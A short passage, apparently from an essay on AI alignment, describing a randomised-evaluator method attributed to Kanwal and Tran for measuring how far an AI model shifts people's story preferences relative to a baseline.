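Kanwal and Tran mention one way to apply the limit on influence despite this problem. Developers can compare what people choose in a fixed situation after each kind of assistant behaviour, without inferring the preferences behind the choices. For example, they could randomly assign evaluators to a month with the assistant or the baseline, then have both groups judge the same new pairs of stories without help. If 75 per cent of one group and 60 per cent of the other chose the tidier story, they would know that the assistant had moved people's choices by 15 percentage points relative to the baseline.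 They would not need to decide which group's taste was authentic, but they would still need to decide whether a 15-point difference was too large.
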